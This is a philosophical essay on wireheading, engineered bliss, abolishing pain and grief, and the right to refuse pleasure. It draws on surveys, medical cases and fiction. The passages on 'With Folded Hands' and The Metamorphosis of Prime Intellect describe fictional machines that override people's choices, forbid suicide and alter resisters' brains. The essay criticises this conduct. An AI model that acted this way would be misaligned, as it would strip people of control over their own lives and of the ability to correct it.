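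In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the experience machine or leaned against it, and 13% said they would enter or leaned towards it. Their training probably does not make them better judges. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the scenario. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46% gave reasons that ignored or embellished the scenario (one reason was that a girlfriend would be sad), compared with 39% of laypeople.

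### How much status quo bias explains

In Weijers's scenario, Boris's life is far more enjoyable inside the machine than outside it, so someone could recommend the machine and still think reality matters. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three of them said he should choose real life. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

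The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh. Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People who really had no preference should also have split about evenly between the boxes. A harder objection to answer is that anyone even slightly unsure about hedonism should choose reality when they can do so without losing any pleasure, just in case it matters. Rowland's respondents didn't have to give up any pleasure, so their answers can't show how much they cared about reality.

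Status quo bias weakens the fourth premise because it explains some refusals without assuming that reality is valuable, though a biased judgement can still be correct. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another explanation. But neither can explain Rowland's result, because Boris has spent equal time in both places and faces the same risks in each. Status quo bias also has trouble explaining De Brigard's first study, in which 13 of the 24 students who knew nothing about real life chose it over the only life they had ever had, although in so small a sample that result is close to chance.

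Judging by all these surveys, most people probably give reality some weight but will trade it for enough pleasure. Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". If it is right, hedonism is false, because pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people. But it doesn't follow that a life of bliss is bad for anyone, since a life can lack something valuable and still be better than most. Critics of wireheading who cite Nozick often need to show that such a life is bad for the person living it, but his argument supports only the conclusion that hedonism is false.

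Status quo bias would also affect people in a machine-run utopia. After a year of bliss, bliss would be the status quo, so a person's wish to continue would be poor evidence that continuing was best for them.

### Pleasure without even the appearance of a life

The user of Nozick's experience machine at least seems to herself to have a life. As far as she knows, she has written poems and somebody loves her. The woman who asked for permanent, absorbing bliss would not have even these illusions. A defender of the experience machine can argue that it provides everything that matters about love and work, because what matters is how they feel from the inside. That argument doesn't apply to the woman's bliss, which doesn't include even the experience of love or work. Only someone who thinks that pleasure is enough by itself can call hers the best kind of life.

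Wireheading has an advantage over the experience machine in that it doesn't have to deceive anyone. Much of Nozick's later case is about deception. He describes a person who is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, although the critics are pretending to admire him, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however happy it felt. But a person with an electrode in her brain can know exactly why she is happy. If she is like Bostrom's walker, she may also be in a real wood with a real friend.

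The part of Nozick's case that still applies to her is about whether feelings fit their objects. He wrote that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Suppose the walker hears that her brother has died and feels just as ecstatic as she did a minute earlier. Her joy has nothing to do with what has happened, even though she isn't wrong about any fact. A hedonist can reply that this is bad for the friend who has to watch but not for the walker. That reply is consistent, but it is still hard to want to be her.

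One of the two surveys closest to wireheading, by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), compared Nozick's machine with an "experience pill", which makes users feel wonderful while they carry on living in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the experience pill to amphetamines or cocaine because it changes feelings without changing perception. In the survey, 29% of respondents would enter the machine, 53% would take the experience pill, and 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities instead of their experiences. Hindriks told Mousa that these results fit Nozick's view quite well, since people were more willing to accept the options that kept them in closer contact with reality.

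Kelly Inglis (2021) described a machine closer to the absorbed woman's request, one that gives a constant heroin-like high without a simulated world. She told participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to one, and asked whether this was a good future that people should want to bring about. Only 5.3% said yes. Because the question was about the whole world, some participants may have been judging the end of civilisation morally rather than considering what is good for one person. The 5.3% is therefore not directly comparable with the 53% from the other survey. Still, both results suggest that people object less to artificial pleasure than to losing everything else.

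### Bostrom's further sources of value

In Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), people can have more than bliss. Astral Codex Ten explains that he treats safe bliss as the worst that can happen there, since anyone who can't find something to do can at least be happy forever. They needn't feel that their life is pointless either. People who take MDMA sometimes call it the most meaningful experience of their lives, and a sufficiently advanced technology could supply that feeling as easily as joy. The remaining worry is that such feelings are a kind of cheating.

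For people who have that suspicion, Bostrom describes other goods, arranged in what he calls five rings of defence. Pleasure is the innermost. The second ring is the texture of experience, which means that people enjoy something worth their attention, such as great art or the laws of physics, perhaps with minds improved for the purpose. The third is activities done for their own sake. The outer two, artificial purpose and "sociocultural entanglement", are his answer to the problem that nobody in a solved world needs anyone else to do anything.

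An artificial purpose is a goal that someone takes on to have something to strive for. Climbing Everest is already like this, since the climber could hire a helicopter. Sociocultural entanglement covers things a machine can't do for someone because it matters who does them. The Independent gives the example of making a gift by hand for someone you love. A machine could make a better scarf, but it wouldn't mean the same to the person who receives it. Bostrom also mentions religious ritual and honouring one's ancestors. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, a robot can't do that for them.

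Some of these sources may eventually offer nothing new, as Shakespeare might after a few decades of study. Bostrom replies that simple pleasures renew themselves, and that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a two-hundredth birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer finds purpose a harder problem. In one of Bostrom's schemes, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb will make a real difference to somebody. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and also doubts that sport would survive if a computer could predict exactly, from an athlete's genes and training plan, how much they will lift in two years.

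Football supporters care about a match even though they know little depends on it, so the reviewer may be asking too much of purpose. But Bostrom's scheme offers little to the woman in permanent, absorbing bliss. She would have only pleasure, the innermost ring, because all the others require a person to pay attention to something, do something or care about somebody. Bostrom makes a good case for feeling bliss while leading a life, but his case is much weaker if bliss replaces that life.

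### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce also wants to replace pain with something better, but his proposal seems to need no extra rings. It relies on a hedonic set-point, a level of happiness to which a person tends to return. According to *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay in favour of a safer kind of wireheading, events have surprisingly little effect on people's happiness in the long run, so Pearce would change the set-point itself.

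Suppose someone's mood now runs from minus 10 on the worst days to plus 10 on the best. Pearce's change might move the whole range to between plus 30 and plus 50, and the gradients are the differences in mood within that new range. Failing an exam would still feel worse than passing, so the person would still have a reason to study, but even failing would feel better than any day of their old life.

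Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, contrasts a higher set-point with utilitronium, a hypothetical state in which matter and energy have been converted into pure, undifferentiated bliss. He thinks utilitronium appeals to almost nobody, partly because people expect not to survive the conversion. Somebody with a higher set-point would keep most of their values, memories and preferences. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay in the same spirit, attributes the low reputation of engineered happiness to Olds's rats. It argues that people think of rats as vermin, so a blissful rat pressing a lever inspires no fellow feeling, and that the image badly misrepresents the options.

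Pearce's proposal avoids most of Nozick's objections. People with a higher set-point would still do things, have characters and live in the real world. They would also keep their judgement, as long as they could still tell a better outcome from a worse one. The proposal also answers Synofzik's complaint that people's moods should still be able to respond to events. But the German patient reached the top of his scale at 4 volts, so Pearce would have to raise the best mood people can reach as well as their average mood.

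The objection about fitting feelings partly survives. News of a brother's death would lower the walker's mood to plus 30, so her feelings would at least move in the right direction, but she would still feel marvellous. Pearce's supporters can say that the level of a person's mood was always somewhat arbitrary, since some people are born cheerful and nobody thinks their good mood at breakfast is a false response to the world. That reply is strong for ordinary days but weaker for grief, where people may think the loss calls for sorrow and not merely for less joy.

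The other doubt is whether people would stay motivated. If every possible outcome is delightful, differences in mood may no longer move them to act. Nobody has tried raising mood this way, and because wanting and liking are partly separate, raising one might impair the other.

On this evidence, Pearce is mostly describing something other than wireheading. A brain intervention sets the overall level of happiness, but events still cause the rises and falls. His proposal therefore survives Nozick's objections, but he can't use it to defend unbroken bliss, which has no gradients. The German patient, who wanted only to be a little happier, was asking for something closer to Pearce's plan than to what the absorbed woman experienced.

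### Judging the year of bliss

Suppose someone asks for one year of unbroken bliss and returns from it in good health. Hedonists should approve, unless ordinary pleasures then seem dull for so many years that the loss outweighs the gain, which a capable machine could presumably prevent. But Nozick thinks most people would give up some happiness to have a life that gets better instead of worse. A year of ecstasy at thirty followed by fifty ordinary years is a steep decline. Hedonists who simply add up pleasure have to ignore whether a life gets better or worse.

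According to desire theories, whether a life of bliss is good for someone depends on what else the person wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a character called Stoicus, who has no sensory pleasure and is satisfied with his life. On these theories, he is already doing well, and a year of bliss he doesn't want would add nothing. A woman who has always been curious about perfect happiness would gain from the year. The same year would be a loss for someone who wants above all to watch her daughter grow up, even though she wouldn't notice the loss at the time.

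Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions philosophers' common assumption that the experience machine refutes hedonism but leaves desire theories unharmed, since most people want real lives. The minority who would plug in are a problem for this assumption, because a simple desire theory implies that the machine is best for them. The same goes for anyone who wants only bliss and never comes to want anything else. A desire theorist who finds that conclusion repellent must explain what is wrong with the desire, which is hard to do without relying on an objective list theory of well-being.

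Objective list theorists would ask what the year replaced. For a lonely person in constant pain, it may have replaced almost nothing of value, in which case it would be a great benefit. Someone with friends and half-finished work would lose a year of both, which is a small loss if people in utopia live for centuries. Nothing in the year harms her, so these theorists can object only to what it leaves out. That objection gets stronger each time she renews. If she never comes back, she has given up everything else on the list, and only a theorist who gives pleasure enormous weight could still think she chose well.

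## Should people be able to switch off pain?

Many people who would turn down a year of bliss would still like the machine to switch off their pain. But "pain" covers at least three things. When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the fingers signal that something is damaging the skin. This signal normally comes with an unpleasant feeling, which is the part people complain about. Emotional pain, such as grief, is also unpleasant but needs no injury. A machine might be able to remove any of these without the others, and the consequences would depend greatly on which it removed.

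Pain asymbolia is the clearest evidence that the pain signal can occur without being unpleasant. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, explains that people with the condition say they are in pain, often intense pain, but are not distressed by it and do nothing to avoid it. Doctors have reported only about thirty cases, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. The first, in 1928, was a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones but never pulled her arm away when her doctors pricked, struck or pinched it. In 1988 another team described six stroke patients who did not react to painful stimuli or threatening gestures, and who seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

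It is less clear where in the brain the unpleasantness arises. The usual candidate is the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain's outer layer. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that nobody has replicated the 1988 finding, and describes a patient who still felt the emotional side of pain although much of his insula was gone. Gerrans also doubts that the brain handles sensation and distress in two separate modules. Other evidence still supports the idea that sensation and distress can separate. Surgeons have used lobotomy as a last resort for chronic pain, and their patients said afterwards that the pain was as strong as ever but no longer troubled them. Unlike people with asymbolia, these patients still flinched from painful things, often more sharply than before.

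Emotional pain is separate from physical pain. Zhang, Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, studied five adults who were born with little or no ability to feel physical pain. All five had a full range of emotions, including painful ones, so a machine that abolished physical pain would not necessarily relieve grief.

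### Life without the signal

These five adults have congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare genetic conditions in which the signal never arises. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes a severe case in a four-year-old called Tanya, whom the surgeon Paul Brand examined. When Tanya was a toddler, her mother heard her laughing in her playpen and found that she had bitten off a fingertip and was painting with the blood. She walked on a dislocated ankle without limping. By the age of eleven she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

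Another of Brand's examples, a student called Jane, was unusually careful and still died at twenty. She cracked her spine trying to lift a wheel of her car, felt nothing, and drove herself to hospital. Some weeks later she got too hot in her plaster cast and tore it off. The fracture healed badly and eventually severed her spinal cord, and she died of a urinary infection she had no warning of.

Brand saw some of the worst cases, but milder ones also involve serious injuries. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan who could feel touch, warmth and tickling but had never felt pain. All of them had injured their lips or tongue by biting, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed at the time.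 The older ones had learned when other people would feel pain, and pretended to be in pain after football tackles. The research had begun with another boy, a street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

It is uncertain how often congenital insensitivity to pain kills. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl with congenital insensitivity* lists accumulated injuries among the things that shorten affected children's lives, but Cox and colleagues found no reports of more early deaths than usual in the three families they studied. For a form of the condition in which people also can't sweat, *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* cites older estimates that nearly 20% of children died before the age of three, though children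 now do considerably better. Overheating is one of the main dangers in that form, and being able to feel pain would not remove that danger.

The adults in Zhang and colleagues' study were between 23 and 57, so a long life is possible. But all of them had lost the ends of some fingers or toes, one had lost a leg below the knee, and two had no useful sight in one eye. Part of this damage came from dry eyes and a proneness to infection, which are features of their particular condition. Zhang and colleagues recommend daily checks of the feet, hands and joints for life. Other people rely on pain for this, hardly noticing that they do, and a machine could presumably do the checks too.

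### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron's case makes painlessness look much more attractive. When she had an operation on her hand in Inverness at 66, she surprised her doctors by needing nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, traced this to two genetic changes that weaken the enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron had about 70% more anandamide in her blood than the people they compared her with.

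Very hot chillies give her only a "pleasant glow". She also seems to feel almost no anxiety. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and told the researchers she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic.

Her condition has drawbacks. She has often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh burning, and her arms and hands are scarred. By the time she had a hip replaced at 65, the joint had degenerated severely without hurting. She often forgets words mid-sentence, or where she has put her keys. This may be part of the same condition, since raising anandamide impairs short-term memory in animals. She also never panics, which is pleasant, but fear sometimes helps people escape danger.

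Even so, many people would accept scars, a worn-out hip and a poor memory in exchange for a life without pain or dread. Cameron may have been luckier than Tanya because her insensitivity isn't complete. She rated her pain at 1 out of 10 on the evening after her hip operation. Her wounds also heal quickly. But she is only one person, and if somebody with the same genes had died young in an accident, doctors might never have learned why. It would be rash for a machine to offer everyone her biology just because she has done well.

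### How selective pain relief is today

No prescription drug reproduces Cameron's condition, but pain drugs have become more selective. Cox and colleagues found that the children in Pakistan lacked a working version of Nav1.7, a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to fire, and hoped that drugs could one day block it. Suzetrigine blocks a related channel, Nav1.8, and acts on the pain signal before it reaches the brain. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved it in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain in adults and called it the first of a new class. Low doses of morphine mainly quieten brain regions involved in distress, so roughly speaking, suzetrigine acts on the pain signal and low-dose morphine on its unpleasantness.

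This selectivity seems to spare patients some of the problems of opioids. *Beyond Opioids*, a review of suzetrigine, reports no signs of impaired brain function or addictive behaviour among more than 2,400 trial participants. But the drug falls well short of switching pain off. *Suzetrigine (a NaV1.8 inhibitor) versus placebo for acute postoperative pain* combined results from patients recovering from bunion removal or a tummy tuck, and found only a modest reduction in pain over the first day or two. *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine* reports that a low-dose opioid combined with paracetamol appeared to work somewhat better than suzetrigine in the bunion trial, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for ibuprofen use.

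Even a perfect block of one channel might not stop all pain. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a woman born without working Nav1.7 who had never felt ordinary pain. Her pelvis fractured, apparently during a painless labour, and nobody realised for two months. The injury damaged a nerve, and she developed pain that felt like electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. She still had this pain six years later.

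### Brand's artificial pain system

Brand had the opposite aim. As a missionary surgeon in India, he came to believe that leprosy patients lost fingers and toes mainly because the disease had destroyed their sense of pain and they kept injuring themselves. If they could get some kind of warning back, they might keep their hands. After he moved to a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, he applied for a government grant to develop "A Practical Substitute for Pain".

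Engineers at Louisiana State University built pressure sensors smaller than a shirt button, and Brand's team fitted them into a glove and a sock. One engineer joked that healthy people would want the system too, because it would have the good parts of pain without the bad. Setting the sensors was harder than expected. The worst damage often came from ordinary pressures repeated thousands of times, as in walking, so no single threshold could separate safe pressures from dangerous ones. Living nerves become more sensitive when the surrounding tissue is inflamed, but the sensors could not. They also cost about $450 each, wore out within a week or two, and sometimes gave false alarms.

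The first warning was a sound from a device like a hearing aid. It hummed at normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger, and made a piercing noise at serious danger. Patients ignored the warnings. A man turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the alarm, decide the glove was wrong again, and keep turning. Flashing lights worked no better, and some patients got bored with the signals.

Brand's team avoided using pain for as long as they could. Eventually a professor on the project told Brand that the team would never protect these limbs unless the signal really hurt, and one of the professor's students built a small coil that gave a harmless but painful electric shock. They taped it in the armpit, a warm part of the body where leprosy usually leaves feeling intact. Some volunteers dropped out, and those who stayed tended to see the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule, perhaps because they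 didn't connect a shock in the armpit with danger to the hand.

Brand gave up hope while watching Charles, a conscientious volunteer, repair a motorcycle. Charles leaned on a wrench to loosen a rusted bolt, and the shock made him jerk backwards. He thought for a moment, reached under his arm and disconnected a wire, then forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. Brand concluded that "any system that allowed our patients freedom of choice was doomed." The project had taken five years and more than a million dollars. Yancey's *God's Astounding Laws of Nature* (2003) reprints a 1978 interview in which Brand says a useful system would have no off switch, or would keep it out of the patient's reach.

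The faulty equipment explains some of this. Patients had good reason to distrust a glove that gave false alarms, and a capable machine could build a better one. But people with a working sense of pain do much the same when they get the chance. Brand saw arthritis patients take such large doses of steroids for their pain that their bones crumbled. He also describes how the basketball player Bob Gross played on a badly injured ankle after the team doctor had numbed it. A bone broke with a snap loud enough to hear across the arena, but Gross ran up and down the court twice before he fell. The injury ended his career early.

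Brand was probably right that people with an off switch will use it when they want something badly enough, but that doesn't mean they shouldn't have one. Brand judged the system as a surgeon would, by whether it saved hands. Charles was an adult who knew what the shock meant and wanted the bolt off. He reconnected the wire when he had finished, so he evidently still cared about his hand.

Brand did accept one complaint about natural pain, that it can't be switched off when the sufferer has noticed the warning and can do nothing more about the cause, as in terminal cancer. He guessed that less than 1% of pain was like this, which is hard to reconcile with the more than one thousand pain centres he says opened in the United States while he lived there. In a machine-run utopia, a floor on suffering would presumably deal with this sort of pain first.

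### Pearce's painless warning

Pearce (2017), in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, agrees that people need the information pain provides but denies that the signal has to hurt. He would keep "functional analogues" of pain without what he calls its "nasty raw feels". In his main version, an injury would make someone less blissful, and the drop would signal them to stop. He also suggests that implants, artificial limbs or robots could take over pain's protective role. He points out that a robot can already avoid corrosive acid without feeling agony.

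Brand's humming glove gave a painless warning, and it failed. Pearce can fairly reply that people could ignore the hum without losing any pleasure, whereas a drop from plus 50 to plus 30 on his scale of moods takes away something they enjoy. Brand's result therefore counts against neutral warnings but leaves open whether a fall in pleasure would work. In Pearce's own example of a hand on a hot stove, the agony makes the person want to pull away without any need for argument. Nobody knows whether a drop from ecstasy to delight would make them pull away as quickly.

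Charles's wire is a bigger problem for Pearce. If someone's bliss faded whenever they leaned too hard on a wrench, they could bring it back by disconnecting the warning. They would have all of Charles's reasons for doing so, and the returning pleasure would be another. Pearce's gradients remove the suffering from the warning, but they don't stop people from switching it off.

Implants look more promising because they needn't rely on how anyone feels. The body already protects itself this way to some extent. Brand explains that when a running child falls and scrapes her knee, a reflex rolls her off it about half a second before she feels the sting. The lobotomy patients also kept flinching from things that no longer distressed them. An implant could extend such reflexes to slower kinds of damage, for example by shifting a person's weight before a sore develops on the foot. But it would also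 have made Charles's hand let go of the wrench, leaving him with less control than the shock did. If he could have overridden the implant, he would probably have done so to keep working on the bolt.

### If the machine prevents injury

This dilemma matters only while injuries do lasting harm. Brand's case for pain rests almost entirely on what happens to bodies without it. If a machine could prevent every injury, or repair every one within minutes, people would no longer need pain as a warning. Tanya could have kept her legs without anyone having to hurt her.

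Repair would interfere with people much less than prevention. To prevent every injury, the machine would have to stop Charles from forcing the bolt, and stop many other people from climbing, boxing or cooking carelessly. If it could mend his hand afterwards, it could leave him alone. Some injuries kill too quickly for repair, so the machine might still have to intervene sometimes, but far less often than natural pain interrupts people.

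The main remaining worry is dependence on the machine. A person without pain would be in Jane's position, with no habit of checking for injuries, if the machine failed or if they entered one of Bostrom's zones where it doesn't help. The obvious precaution is to make the change reversible and have pain return by default whenever the protection stops. Unlike Tanya, an adult who gave up pain at forty would also remember from experience that a hot stove burns.

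People might also worry that a painless society would become callous, but the little evidence on this is reassuring. Gerrans cites research in which people born unable to feel pain felt distress at pictures of other people's injuries. Brand noticed a different sort of detachment. His painless patients became so absorbed in a task that they seemed not to count their hands as part of themselves. This was disastrous in Carville, where the damage to their hands was permanent, but it might be only a little strange if a machine could repair them.

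### What is left of the case for grief

Grief differs from physical pain because it has never been much use as a warning. Once somebody has died, the people grieving can do nothing to prevent the loss. The machine might make bereavement rarer by keeping people alive for centuries, but people would still leave each other, and some would still die in places where they had asked it not to intervene.

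Pearce thinks biotechnology should abolish grief, along with other psychological pains such as loneliness and rejection. He points out that more than 800,000 people a year kill themselves, mainly because of psychological distress, so nobody should assume that emotional pain is milder than physical pain. To those who think suffering builds character, he answers that long periods of low mood make people helpless, while happier people are more robust. That seems right about prolonged misery, but it is less relevant to a few months of grief after a death.

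Brand's defence of guilt doesn't justify keeping grief either. In the 1978 interview he compares guilt to physical pain, and says it is useful only if it pushes someone to right a wrong. A widow has usually done nothing wrong, and she can't bring her husband back. If grief is worth keeping, it must be for a reason other than its usefulness as a signal.

The most likely reason is that some feelings fit what has happened and others don't, which is also why the walker's joy at her brother's death was so disturbing. Many people would say that being sad about a death is part of having loved the person. Cameron's case can't settle the matter, because questionnaires on anxiety and depression don't measure grief. But the argument justifies only some grief, for some time. It doesn't justify leaving a widow unable to get out of bed three years later, or leaving her to lie awake with a tight chest if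 the machine can relieve that without taking away her sorrow.

It also gives the machine no reason to refuse her if she wants all of it gone, but she may not be sure that she does. A grieving person can want the pain to stop and also not want to be someone who feels nothing about the death, which is a second-order desire of the kind Frankfurt described. Someone who switches off grief by mistake may feel perfectly well and never think of asking for it back, whereas burns would soon reveal the mistake of switching off physical pain. The machine therefore has good reason to offer her a week's relief before a permanent change, and to ask her again when the week is over and the grief has returned. Some people will refuse all of this help and claim a right to be unhappy.

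## Can a person refuse the pleasure on offer?

The most famous claim to a right to be unhappy comes from John, known as the Savage, in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). John grew up on a reservation in New Mexico and has come to the World State, where people are healthy and contented and take a euphoric drug called soma whenever they feel unhappy. Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, points out that John is claiming the right to be unhappy. Mond lists what that would include, such as old age, cancer, lice, typhoid and constant fear of tomorrow. John claims them all, and Mond tells him he is welcome to them.

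The right does John little good. Mond won't let him join the misfits the state sends to remote islands, because he wants to continue his experiment with John. John moves to a lighthouse to live alone, and sightseers arrive in helicopters to watch him whip himself. One night he ends up drugged with soma in the middle of their orgy, and the next day he hangs himself.

Other people won't leave John alone, the drug is always within reach, and he has nobody to refuse it with. Together, these problems defeat him. In a machine-run utopia, they could come separately. The machine might force happiness on people who refuse it, its offer might wear them down over the years, or everyone they know might accept, leaving them isolated.

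### Forced happiness

The World State rarely needs force, because its technicians condition people from before birth to want what they are going to get. John throws a hospital's soma ration out of a window, shouting that he will make the workers free whether they want to be or not. The workers riot, and the police calm them with soma vapour. John is in the wrong here too, because a right to be unhappy covers only a person's own life, and he is exercising it on behalf of people who want their soma.

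Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), is about machines that use force. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, tells one of them that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It answers that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. Another tells him driving is too dangerous for human beings.

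The humanoids' slogan lists obeying people before guarding them from harm, but the humanoids put guarding first whenever the two conflict. They also count unhappiness as a harm, so they treat any objection to them as a symptom of it. They forbid suicide and operate on the brains of people who keep resisting. Their inventor, Sledge, wakes from the operation with no memory of his past and says he is happy. His approval is no evidence that the operation was good for him, because the surgeons could have made him approve whatever else they did to him.

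In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, aliens called the Super Happy People make it their rule to end suffering wherever they find it, with or without the sufferers' consent. They want to remove pain from human minds. In exchange, they will take on some human values, and all the species involved will adopt a harmless version of a third species' custom of eating its young. The aliens are fairer than the humanoids because they impose changes on themselves too, but a human who wants to stay the same still can't refuse.

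In the ending that Yudkowsky calls the true one, humans escape by blowing up a star, killing up to fifteen billion people. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions among readers is to prefer the other ending, in which the aliens get their way. This is only weak evidence that people don't mind forced happiness, because a reader could value the freedom to refuse very highly and still think it doesn't justify that many deaths.

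### Contracts not to be rescued

Prime Intellect, the machine in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994), gives people much more room to refuse. It is a computer with power over the whole universe, and it follows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids it to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law makes it obey human orders unless they conflict with the First.

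A strict reading of the First Law would make Prime Intellect as protective as the humanoids. But Death Jockeys, who seek out painful and lethal experiences for sport, have negotiated a contract with it. Prime Intellect agrees to leave them in danger until they die, and then restores them to life and health. The contract holds even if they change their minds halfway through.

Williams explains that the contracts only narrowly hold. Under each law, Prime Intellect divides the impact of acting by the impact of not acting, and it must act when the result falls below 1. When a player changes their mind, the ratio drops to about 1.06, so the machine only just stays out. Early contracts had no time limit. Under one of them, Caroline, the main character, drove an old enemy called AnneMarie insane, and AnneMarie became a permanent wirehead. That lowered the ratio from 1.12 to 0.99, low enough to end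 the contracts. Prime Intellect then required time limits, and the ratio recovered to 1.06.

These contracts give people a right to suffer but no right to die, since nobody can refuse the revival. They also depend on how the machine rates the people who sign them. The right to suffer is closer to a permission, because it disappears when a number falls from 1.06 to 0.99, and every player almost lost it after one disaster.

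Lawrence, the programmer who built Prime Intellect, forbade it to probe the workings of anyone's mind, but it will stimulate a particular neuron if the person tells it which one. Some people find their own pleasure points this way, turn the stimulation up and never do anything else. Caroline compares this to a black hole and argues that everyone will fall in eventually, because they have forever to do it. She is trying to persuade Prime Intellect that it has done more harm than good, and she succeeds.

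Her argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the chance of giving in never shrinks towards zero. A refuser with one chance in a thousand of giving in each year has a 94% chance of lasting sixty years, about a 55% chance of lasting six hundred, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. But if refusing becomes a habit and her yearly chance of giving in halves every century, she has about an 82% chance of never giving in, even if she is immortal.

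Caroline also assumes that nobody comes back from wireheading. That is true of the novel's wireheads, but most of the soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam stopped when they got home. If people can leave the bliss, only some will be in it at any given time, which is much less frightening than a state no one can leave.

Williams himself draws a more paternalist conclusion. In a later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he writes that the machine has learned not to rely entirely on what people think they need. He also suspects that immortal people would have to lose something periodically, perhaps by gradual forgetting, and that they would dislike any method that worked. He may be right about both, but Williamson's humanoids could have used the first point to justify operating on Sledge, and a machine that forced people to forget for their own good would override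 them just as the humanoids did.

### An offer that is always there

A machine that never forces pleasure on anyone might still do harm by offering it. Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* (2008) begins with the reason to doubt this. If someone is doing X and gains a new option Y that they know is worse, they can keep doing X. An ideally rational agent therefore never does worse by having more options, and an agent that regretted gaining one would be admitting that it couldn't trust itself to choose well.

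The argument holds only if the agent knows that Y is worse and loses nothing by dismissing it, and if other people behave as they would have anyway. One commenter on the essay gives a case in which they don't. Some couples would like a prenuptial agreement but would rather the law required one. Asking for one may anger the other person, so even a perfectly rational fiancé can be worse off for having the choice.

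Human beings fail the other conditions as well. Considering an option takes effort, and Yudkowsky jokes that anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in one line of code if the winning move were the only legal one. A diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may feel the other thirteen as losses. People also sometimes choose an option they know is worse.

Yudkowsky suggests that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. He imagines a computer game with a long, difficult route to the goal and a corridor beside it that avoids every enemy and still gives the player all the rewards. The player refuses to use the corridor because it would spoil the game they paid for, but they can always see it out of the corner of their eye. Yudkowsky suspects that knowing about it would spoil the game anyway. He also imagines a Devil who makes someone miserable just by offering wishes, without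 having to grant any.

Some games are already a little like this. One commenter plays Skyrim on a hard setting because it is more satisfying, but feels tempted to lower the difficulty after every bad fight. Marathon runners, however, don't seem to mind that a bus could take them to the finish. The difference is probably in what people want. The corridor is tempting because it leads to the same goal and rewards as the hard route. A bus doesn't give runners what they came for, and permanent bliss wouldn't give people what they want if they want to raise a child or finish a symphony. It would tempt them most on the days, possibly very many, when the child or the symphony was making them miserable.

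### Evidence on choice and willpower

Later research has weakened the evidence behind *Harmful Options*. Yudkowsky based the claim that too much choice makes people unhappy on some of the research behind the psychologist Barry Schwartz's book *The Paradox of Choice*, though not on the book itself. The classic experiment is from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). Shoppers who stopped at a table of 24 jams bought a jar only 3% of the time, compared with 30% at a table of six. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd's *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost exactly zero.

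The results behind that average varied a lot. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman's *Choice Overload* (2015) covered 99 results and found that large selections do cause trouble under certain conditions, for example when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they like. Both conditions would often hold with a machine that could provide anything. But such a machine could also narrow the list on request, and someone refusing bliss has a different problem, because they face one very attractive option rather than too many options.

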